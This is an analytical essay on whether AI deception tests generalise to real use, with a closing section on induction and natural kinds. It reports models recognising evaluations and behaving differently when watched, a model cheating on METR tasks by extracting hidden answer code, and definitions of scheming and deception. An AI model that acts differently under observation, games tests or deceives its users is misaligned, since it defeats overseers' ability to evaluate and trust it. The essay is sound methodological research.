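Only 459 of the 2,880 outputs (15.9%) were correct. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 84 percentage points, and interprets the gap as the effect of conveying an evaluation only implicitly. But the 15.9% combines evaluation prompts with deployment prompts. On the evaluation prompts alone, the model was correct in 458 of 1,440 cases (31.8%), which makes the gap 68 points. Also, in most of the errors, the model produced no label rather than choosing the wrong one of the two.

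The table is more informative than the gap because it shows that 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse", so the model had practically stopped distinguishing evaluation from deployment. It had apparently learned to react to particular wordings rather than to being evaluated, an example of fragile dependence.

Santos-Grueiro argues that the experiment is evidence against the idea that training naturally avoids conditional policies. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly produce one. But every training prompt came with both answers, so a model could fit the data only by learning a conditional policy. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would learn one from data that didn't require it.

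### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real-use transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

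These scores depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08. In real conversations, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

OpenAI found even clearer recognition when Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from an evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. A recognition rate of 99% is therefore realistic, at least when someone asks the model directly. Li and colleagues treat answers to a direct question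 as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

Evaluation awareness can also be measured by what a model says in its own reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which gives evidence that training for capabilities alone can produce metagaming, or reasoning about the oversight process, in OpenAI's o3. If so, developers can't prevent metagaming just by changing their safety training.

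More recent models continue the pattern. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes stated evaluation awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models". The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, calls those models' rates significant and adds that they do not always state their awareness.

In January 2026, Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model very often said it suspected it was being tested. According to a passage from the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo therefore did not believe that these favourable results provided much evidence.

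Still, what a model says about being tested is an unreliable measure of whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary prompts. A grader found no sign of stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would state it. The rate of such statements can also change with a model's style. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Internal evidence suggested that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

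Studies also define evaluation awareness differently. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separate the belief that a question comes from an exam or benchmark from the belief that the user is testing the model. A model could think that a student had pasted in an exam question, and so not suspect that it was being tested. Two studies that count such cases differently will report different rates for the same replies.

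### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The calculation with 99% recognition assumes that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. The evidence for this assumption is much more mixed.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it, so at least some of its good behaviour in those tests depended on the representation that researchers had suppressed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports effects in both directions. Models sometimes aimed to pass the test, and sometimes complied more readily with harmful requests because there seemed to be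 no real consequences.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, kept the task the same and changed only its description. They gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, so the first drop alone doesn't show that models behave better under observation. The comparison between a declared test and a declared real situation matters most for inferring behaviour in use, and there compliance was on average only one percentage point higher in the test.

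Individual models varied much more than the average. One model's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. Of the 140 combinations of model and description, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. With a grader that only looked for keywords, just one did, which would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The models were also fairly small, and a sentence announcing a test may affect a model differently from cues it picks up by itself.

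Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites a 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

Many current models can thus recognise tests, but only some clearly behave differently as a result, and the change does not always make them look better than they are. This is a reason not to dismiss every evaluation that models can recognise. But a developer assessing one particular model cannot tell from the average over other models whether that model is an exception.

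### Realistic tests and real conversations

Evaluators can respond most directly by making tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test from its artificial environment and recognising it from the task. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic by copying the files, tools and interruptions of real work, but the task may reveal the test whatever they do. Many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to AI models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test.

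Researchers can measure how far the environment is responsible by holding the task constant. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares simulated versions of real tasks with transcripts of the same tasks in actual use, and counts how often a judge finds the simulation more realistic. Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison for coding agents. One language model imitated the responses of the agent's software tools, and another tried to pick the real continuation of each session. With little supporting information, the simulation passed as real only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, it passed 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would if the judge were guessing. This shows only that one judge could not reliably pick the real session, and a different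 or later model might do better.

Evaluators can also build tests from real usage. Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, which brought all three of their measures of awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If such replays reduced recognition from 99% to 10% in the worked example, 10,000 tests would produce about 90 deceptions instead of one, and a run with no deceptions would be practically impossible.

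Replayed conversations may still carry cues that the model is being tested. Li and colleagues used a new model to regenerate up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but the original model still influenced how test-like the conversations scored. OpenAI's main replay study also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from outside developers.

The conversations in which deception would do the most damage are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample of real conversations contains few or none of them. Evaluators can write such conversations themselves, but dramatic invented scenarios are often the easiest for the model to recognise as tests.

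### Measuring the effect of awareness

A developer can vary the cues that reveal a test, rather than try to remove them all, and measure whether the rate of deception changes. If tests that look increasingly like real use produce no more deception than obvious tests, that is evidence that recognising the test makes little difference. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results so that readers can judge how much the results might depend on recognition.

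The comparison needs a large enough group of tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests. In the worked example, only about 100 of the 10,000 tests go unrecognised, and they contain one deception on average. More than a third of the time, the developer would find no deception in either group and could wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect. About 300 unrecognised tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one deception. The developer can get these by running 30,000 tests of the original kind or by building 300 that the model mistakes for real use.

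The second option usually takes far fewer resources, but the developer has to know that the model did not recognise those tests. Asking the model directly may raise the suspicion that the developer wants to measure, and the model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developer can also vary the cues, but only the ones it has thought of. These cues can be very specific. In the Llama experiment, the model switched perfectly between its two policies under one pair of system prompts, but almost never under other prompts with the same meaning.

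## How does the definition of deception shape what the tests can show?

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in real use, the number of deceptions counted would still depend on what the graders were told to look for. Reynolds points out that if a scoring rule misjudges the observed replies, the results are already wrong before anyone generalises from them.

### From a broad worry to a number

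*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work behind such a number into stages. Evaluators start with a broad worry, such as deception, and narrow it to a behaviour type by listing what counts and what doesn't. They write tests that give the model opportunities for that behaviour. Then they instruct a grader, which includes deciding how much evidence a verdict needs and how to settle borderline cases.

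Choices at one stage of an evaluation limit what later stages can find. In their own audit, the researchers narrowed deception to "conversational misrepresentation", roughly a significant claim that conflicts with the available evidence or goes beyond it. They picked six forms of misrepresentation, such as fabricating evidence, and wrote 20 scenarios for each. A deceptive tactic outside these six forms would turn up only by accident.

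They then kept the definition fixed and varied the other choices. GPT-5.5 held six-turn conversations with a simulated user, and a grader found no violation in 82% of them. Rerunning the conversations under the same settings gave between 82% and 87%. The figure rose above 90% when a different model played the user, and also when the grader flagged only unambiguous violations. It fell to about 80% when the grader flagged any plausible sign of one.

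Changing the grader had the largest effect. Three models each graded the same 120 conversations from each of three tested models, and found violations in these shares:

| Tested model | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Opus 4.7 | Graded by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

All the graders had the same written rules, but their results differed. GPT-5.5 looks the most honest when it does the grading, and Opus 4.7 looks the most honest when either of the other graders does. Graders with similar totals can also disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 flagged nearly the same share of GPT-5.5's conversations, but of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged plain factual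 lapses.

### Four definitions of deception

Under the simplest definition, any false statement is deception. A grader can apply it by checking the statement against the facts, without knowing the model's beliefs or aims. But this definition treats an honest mistake as deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of 720 software tasks, tries to avoid this by giving its grader a separate label for errors, "Hallucination or Capability Failure", alongside honest response and deceptive response.

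A narrower definition counts as deception only statements that contradict what the model otherwise reports believing. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for this by putting the model in a situation that rewards a lie, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. Separately, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory statement under pressure counts as a lie.

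Their formal definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement. The researchers build that intent into the scenarios rather than checking for it in each reply, so they observe an inconsistency under pressure. Their hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated results 86.4% of the time.

Measuring honesty by accuracy instead of consistency can reverse a conclusion. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers to the neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest under pressure (−0.60). A developer who measured honesty by accuracy would have concluded that models trained with more computing power were more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed, but accuracy and consistency are still different measures.

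Researchers can also probe a belief with an easier question. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a test in which the model answers a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same fact. If the model gets only the simpler one right, the researchers count this as only partial evidence of deception, because the complex question may have been too hard.

Intentional or causal definitions ask why the model made the statement. Ward and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2023, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns the idea into a check that a computer can run. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

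S intends to influence T's decision ∧ T believes φ ∧ S does not believe φ ∧ φ is false

In a small simulated game, software can use the agents' policies to check each part of the definition. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so researchers have to infer intent from how its behaviour changes with the situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

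The same doubt applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It misleads Alice, but it is probably responding to her name as trained, without trying to influence what she believes. To show intent, an evaluator would need evidence that the model lies when a lie would change the listener's decision and doesn't lie when it wouldn't.

Scheming, which researchers define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", is the most demanding category. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) breaks it into several claims: the model has a goal that people don't want it to have, pursues it without instruction, and hides it because it knows that people would object. The model may also know that it is an AI system and try to influence its own training. A single conversation can hardly establish all this. An evaluator has to find the same goal in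 different situations, including some where nothing in the prompt suggests it.

Other studies define deception by its effect on people. In one dataset described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a conversation with a dishonest agent counted as deceptive if the participant gave up a correct answer or lost more than 20% of their confidence in it, so a lie that nobody believed would not count. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instead asked people to judge whether a reply would leave a reader with a misleading impression, even if every sentence in it was true, and told them not to infer intent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) requires a systematic pattern of causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which excludes an isolated lapse.

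### Three rates from the same 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts. Forty contain a false statement, and in 12 of those the statement contradicts the belief the model reports when asked neutrally. In three of the 12, further experiments show signs of intent, because the model stops making the statement when the statement can no longer affect the user's decision.

| Definition | What the evaluator must observe | Transcripts | Rate | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
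|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The statement and the facts | 40 | 4% | 40,000 |
| Statement against reported belief | The statement and the model's neutral answers | 12 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Intent to mislead | How the statement depends on its effect on the user | 3 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

Each count is correct under its own definition. The choice of definition matters far more here than chance, since sampling error alone would put the rate of false statements between about 2.9% and 5.4%. An evaluator who looked for scheming and read one transcript at a time would probably find none, and a press release could then describe the whole evaluation as clean.

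The right rate to use depends on the decision. A false statement about a refund can cost a customer money whether or not the model intended to deceive, so a shop should look at the 4%. A safety team worried about models undermining their supervisors would care more about the three cases with signs of intent.

Real categories don't always nest like this. If a model holds a false belief and contradicts it under pressure, it may say something true, but Ren and colleagues would still count that as a lie. A model can also deceive without saying anything false. If in another 20 transcripts the model misleads the user only by leaving something out, none of the table's three rows includes them, though the model might have intended to mislead in some of them.

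### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

A recent measurement of ability shows how much classification can matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

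In June 2026 METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

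| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all the estimates use the same runs of the same model. Counting the runs as failures estimates what the model achieves within the rules, while counting them as successes estimates what it can get a passing score on. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

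METR had a standard rule and a written definition of cheating, but still did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

### Categories that don't match the harm

A developer can define deception carefully, find none in its tests, and still miss the behaviour that people fear. Ren and colleagues restrict their benchmark to explicit falsehoods and exclude lies of omission. This makes grading easier, but an AI sales assistant could pass every such test without ever mentioning that a ticket is non-refundable. Finding no explicit lies is therefore hardly evidence about omissions.

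*AgentDecept* (2026) uses a wider category for AI agents that work with software tools. The category covers inventing facts, concealing them and being evasive, and requires no proof of intent. To exclude ordinary failures, the benchmark lists cases that don't count, including honest uncertainty, open refusal, and trust in a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to doubt. Silence counts as concealment only if the model knew the fact and omitting it would leave the user with a false understanding of something important.

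A narrow definition of deception can suit a particular purpose. Smith and colleagues study only strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. They exclude flattery, although it misleads people, because developers can measure it and train it away, whereas a strategically deceptive model might undermine those methods. This is a good reason for research on deception detectors to cover only strategic deception, but it doesn't entitle a developer to tell customers that a model "never deceives" because no strategic deception was detected.

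Categories can also be too broad. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The study counted attempts to rewrite the board as hacking, which seems fair. It also counted unexpected moves because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might just have been playing badly.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles included evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

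The review depends on classification too. For the 46 articles that two experts coded, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the review draws on conference papers, it also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which probably include many of the safety tests behind developers' claims. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state what a contested term does not cover, as *AgentDecept* does in its list of exclusions.

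### "That was confusion, not deception"

Suppose a developer claims that its model never deceives users. A tester then produces a transcript in which the model told a customer that a refund had gone through, although the model's own log showed that the payment had failed. The developer replies that this wasn't deception because the model was confused.

The reply may be correct. Smith and colleagues describe three reasons why apparent deception may not be strategic. The model may have produced a trained reflex, as with Alice. It may have been playing a role that the prompt suggested. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its statement was false but honest.

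But if the developer can choose among these explanations after seeing each transcript, no transcript can refute the claim. In the earlier example, the developer could explain the three cases with signs of intent as one reflex, one role and one changed belief, and then report that the evaluation found no deception. Popper objected to rescuing theories in this way, because a claim such as "the model never deceives, except when we decide that it was confused" is compatible with any result.

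A genuine explanation makes testable predictions. If the model was confused about the refund, it should also say that the payment went through when someone asks it neutrally, and its mistakes should harm the shop about as often as they help it. If the statement was a reflex, the model should make it even to a customer who can see the failed payment. If it was playing a role, the behaviour should disappear once nothing in the prompt suggests a fiction. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about tennis, where wrongly calling one serve out doesn't show whether a player is cheating, but a pattern of such calls can.

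The developer should also apply its explanation to every transcript. If it re-examines only the three that its graders flagged, it can only lower the count of deceptions, even though the same closer reading might show that some of the other 997 are deceptive. A critic who wants a dramatic result could introduce the opposite bias by picking the worst of the 28 false statements that contradicted no reported belief and presenting them as lies.

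### Do evaluators see deception that isn't there?

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think that research on scheming has favoured dramatic results. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later made systematic recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

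They see similar weaknesses in studies of AI. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal, such as the report that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Other studies lack a useful control condition. When researchers tell a model to give wrong answers on dangerous topics and it does, it behaves as one would expect of any model that follows instructions.

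The cover story can also make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. A model told both to finish its task no matter what and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. The same wavering would not cause alarm if the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to recommend. Summerfield and colleagues argue that deception requires a model to mislead someone while privately representing the truth, and that researchers who cannot show both should avoid the word or use it cautiously.

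Some critics of AI evaluation go further and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this rule has an absurd consequence. Let E be deceptive behaviour in a test, H the hypothesis that the system can deceive intentionally, and A some internal feature that such an ability would need. The rule says that E alone leaves the probability of H unchanged, Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). Its supporters also accept that behaviour becomes informative once we know whether A is present, and that A makes H more likely. Rushing proves that these beliefs together imply

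Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E)

A system that fails to behave deceptively is then more likely to have the feature that deception needs.

For example, suppose that among systems with the feature, the probability of H is 90% if they behave deceptively and 70% if they don't. Among systems without it, the figures are 30% and 10%. The rule requires the overall probability of H to be the same whether or not systems behave deceptively. If that probability is 50%, a third of the systems that behave deceptively must have the feature, compared with two thirds of those that don't. But the feature is supposed to help produce the behaviour, so it should be more common among systems that behave deceptively.

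Rushing argues that weakening the rule, so that behaviour counts as very slight evidence, causes similar problems unless the behaviour is common anyway. He recommends asking how likely the observed behaviour would be under each theory of the system, and changing the theories if the behaviour is surprising.

The proof is a good answer to anyone who dismisses behavioural tests altogether, but Summerfield and colleagues instead ask for controls and replication, which help to establish how likely the behaviour would be without intent. The evidence is also usually a grader's reading of a transcript rather than the behaviour itself. If a grader reports intent in 90% of transcripts from a model that has it and 80% from one that doesn't, a report of intent multiplies the odds of intent by only 1.125.

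Researchers who worry about catastrophic harm might reply that they should accept weak evidence of scheming because waiting for proof could be disastrous. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a hypothesis shouldn't change how researchers assess the evidence for it. Both can be right, since a developer can take precautions against scheming that it considers improbable without overstating the evidence.

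A different response is to remove intent from the definition, as *AgentDecept* and *Confidently Deceptive* do. An evaluator can then report that a model misled its users without taking a position on whether it intended to. This avoids most of the over-attribution criticism, but the results no longer support conclusions about hidden goals. Evaluators can also look for intent in the model's written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues call such reasoning suggestive, though it may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on it sound for the models they discuss, but doubt that this will remain true.

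### What better procedures can repair

If a developer publishes its definition of deception before testing, with worked borderline cases and a rule for uncertain ones, it cannot quietly change the definition later to avoid counting an embarrassing transcript. Publishing early doesn't make the definition right, however. Testers may find a harmful behaviour that nobody had thought of, and then the developer ought to change the definition. It can do so openly by keeping the old transcripts, regrading them under the new definition, and reporting both results.

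Measuring agreement between graders shows whether a definition is clear enough to apply. For rare behaviours, the plain percentage of agreement is almost useless. Suppose two graders each flag 12 of 1,000 transcripts, but never the same one. They agree on 976 transcripts, or 97.6%, because both left those unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, κ is about −0.01, so the graders agree no better than chance.

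Agreement can also vary with the subject. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled the replies in 600 scenarios, and their agreement (κ) was 0.93 for economic scenarios but 0.55 for educational ones. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might have agreed on different labels. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a game between AI agents, reports agreement of 0.71 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers conventionally treat alpha values between 0.667 and 0.8 as tentative. A clearer rule might remove many of the disagreements in this study, which clustered in a few similar borderline cases.

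High agreement among graders does not show that they are right. In the early 20th century, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans tap out the answers to sums. They could agree that he had tapped the right number, but they were wrong about how he did it. His trainer was giving him unconscious cues. Two language models that have learned to associate secrecy with bad intent could likewise agree on a transcript and both misread it.

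Reporting results under several definitions lets readers find the rate that fits their decision. Fogliato and colleagues add that a comparison between models deserves confidence only if the difference is larger than the shift caused by reasonable changes in the measurement. Their audit did not show either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 to be more honest than the other. But somebody still has to choose which definitions to include, and a developer that reports rates of 4%, 1.2% and 0.3% may advertise only the lowest.

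All three procedures would work equally well for a category that is useless for prediction. Graders could follow a published rule and agree perfectly on which replies contain an even number of words, but nobody would expect this classification to predict anything about the next million uses. It is disputed whether a category must reflect real similarities between cases to support such predictions.

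## Why might induction need objective categories?

Many philosophers think that observed cases support a conclusion about unobserved ones only if the conclusion uses objective categories, which group things by their real similarities or causes, regardless of anyone's interests or habits. Deceptive replies may form such a category because they may share a cause, unlike replies with an even number of words, which have nothing else in common.

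### Generalising by forming concepts

McCaskey (2020) makes the most ambitious argument for this view in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*. Philosophers today usually treat induction as a step between sentences, such as from "this swan is white" and "that swan is white" to "all swans are white". McCaskey traces this approach to Richard Whately, who proposed in 1826 that every induction has an unstated premise, that what is true of the observed cases is true of all. But Francis Bacon in the 17th century and William Whewell in the 19th saw induction mainly as a method of classifying things.

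McCaskey, siding with Bacon and Whewell, argues that people generalise when they form a concept, before they infer anything from it. Anyone who has the concept of a swan already treats the swans on this pond, swans in other countries and swans that have not yet hatched as one sort of thing.

Suppose a traveller who has seen only white swans meets a large black bird with a long neck. The bird refutes "all swans are white" only if it is a swan, and looking at more white swans won't settle whether it is. McCaskey concludes that without an objective way to classify the bird, nobody can know whether the claim has been refuted.

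The swan example alone shows only that the traveller needs a criterion people agreed on before the bird turned up, and that criterion could be arbitrary. If everyone had agreed to call any water bird with a neck longer than 50 centimetres a swan, the traveller could settle the question by measuring the bird's neck. But an arbitrary criterion gives no reason to expect unobserved birds that meet it to share a colour, and the case for objective categories has to rest on this point.

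Bacon thought the reason to generalize must come from knowing causes. McCaskey imagines a scholar who has noticed that French, Russian and Chinese gunpowder all get hot when lit, and asks whether all gunpowder does. Bacon would have said that the scholar first needs to know what heat is, rather than test more gunpowder. In his *Novum Organum* of 1620, Bacon compared cases of heat with contrasting cases and concluded that heat is a restrained, expanding motion of a body's small particles. If he was right, anyone who produces this motion in any material produces heat, even if nobody has tried that material before.

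McCaskey, in *Induction in the Socratic Tradition*, explains that Bacon wanted such a definition to let him move to unfamiliar cases without losing certainty. We can easily predict that the next piece of butter will melt in a hot pan, but it is harder to predict what cheese, wax or a newly invented material will do. An AI developer has the same problem when using test conversations to predict how a model will behave in a customer's sales negotiations.

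McCaskey's main example of a certain and exceptionless conclusion is "All magnets attract iron." Over a long time, people have compared materials in so many ways that they would sooner stop calling something a magnet than accept a magnet that doesn't attract iron. They have not made white feathers a requirement for being a swan. "All magnets attract iron" and "All swans are white" both come from induction, but only the first allows no exceptions, and counting more swans would not change that.

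Whewell added that scientists often have to invent the concept they need. Newton used a new concept of mass to connect facts about falling apples, the moon, comets and the tides. Whewell's most demanding test of such a concept, consilience, was whether it also explained facts of a different kind from those it was made for. Newton developed his law of gravitation to explain orbits, but it also explained the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell expected scientists to move the boundaries of their concepts as they learned more, and thought a definition should come at the end of an inquiry.

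### Cholera and dew

For centuries, doctors identified cholera by its symptoms. They could say what usually happened to patients, but little that held without exception. In 1884 Robert Koch announced that a comma-shaped bacterium caused the disease, and soon began to separate "real" cholera from other illnesses with similar symptoms. By 1910, as McCaskey recounts, the bacterium had become the defining feature of cholera. Doctors could then say with certainty that a person who never comes into contact with it will not get cholera. Such a person might still die with the same symptoms, but the illness would not be cholera.

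Something similar happened with dew. William Charles Wells found that it forms when water vapour condenses on a surface that loses heat by radiation faster than its surroundings warm it. Botanists later discovered that some of the morning drops on plants come out of the plants' own pores. They called this guttation instead of treating the drops as exceptions to Wells's explanation.

These examples also show what McCaskey means by an objective classification. He writes that people choose definitions at their discretion, for the benefits the classification brings. Doctors adopted Koch's definition because it helped them prevent and treat disease, so their interests played a part. But it helped them only because the bacterium did cause many of the cases they had been treating. This kind of objectivity is weaker than complete independence from human interests.

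However, he draws the strong conclusion that people can make unqualified universal statements if, and only if, they get their concepts right. The examples support the "if", because once a definition includes a cause, whatever necessarily follows from the cause is true of every member of the class. They give less support to the "only if", because successes with good concepts can't show that there is no other way to reach such statements.

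### Why kinds support predictions

Even a prediction that allows exceptions may need objective categories. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, finds this problem in the work of John Locke. Locke supposed that the observable properties of a substance depend on the structure of its tiny parts, but that people could class substances only by convention. Suppose every observed sample of a substance dissolves in acid because of its inner structure. Unless we have some reason to think that other samples have a similar structure, we have no reason to expect them to dissolve too. An arbitrary class gives us no such reason, so even a guess about the next sample has no basis.

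*Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) begins with a puzzle about ravens from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf would seem to support, yet a green leaf is surely not evidence about ravens. Quine's solution was that ravens form a kind, whereas non-ravens are just everything else. A category can therefore be projectible, in Goodman's sense, even if the category of everything outside it is not.

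Quine thought that people's first categories come from a sense of similarity that evolution gave them, because animals whose inductions regularly fail tend to die before they reproduce. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how standards of similarity based on scientific theory gradually replace this sense. Whales look like fish, for example, but biologists class them as mammals.

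This supports only the modest requirement that categories match the world well enough for most predictions to succeed, and people can improve them later. It also gives little reassurance about a new subject. Natural selection prepared people to notice lies told by other people, and the same sense of similarity might sort a language model's replies badly.

Boyd gives a more detailed account, in which many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The members of a species share most of their anatomy and behaviour, partly because they interbreed. No single feature has to be present in every member, and some populations fall between two species. Boyd thinks biologists would be wrong to remove these borderline cases by stipulating a sharp boundary, because new species arise from such populations.

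Boyd requires a category to fit the causes at work in the world to the extent that people use it for induction or explanation, and no further. Scientists have to discover what a gene is, but anyone can decide what counts as a fish fork. Legal marriage in New York is a mixture, since it involves consent, a psychological matter, and fairly arbitrary rules about who may conduct the ceremony. Boyd's requirement therefore applies very widely, including to social categories, but it allows vague boundaries. If a mechanism holds a cluster together imperfectly, observing some members supports claims about what most members do, but usually not a universal claim.

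Hilary Kornblith built on Boyd's account in a 1993 book that Sankey discusses at length in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*. Kornblith argued that the world contains such clusters and that human minds tend to form concepts that fit them. If the categories of mature sciences only grouped things by noticeable features that suited people's interests, it would be a miracle that predictions based on them are so accurate. Because this argument uses successful predictions as evidence for real kinds, it is stronger for "gold", which has a long record of such predictions, than for "deception by a language model", which hardly has one yet.

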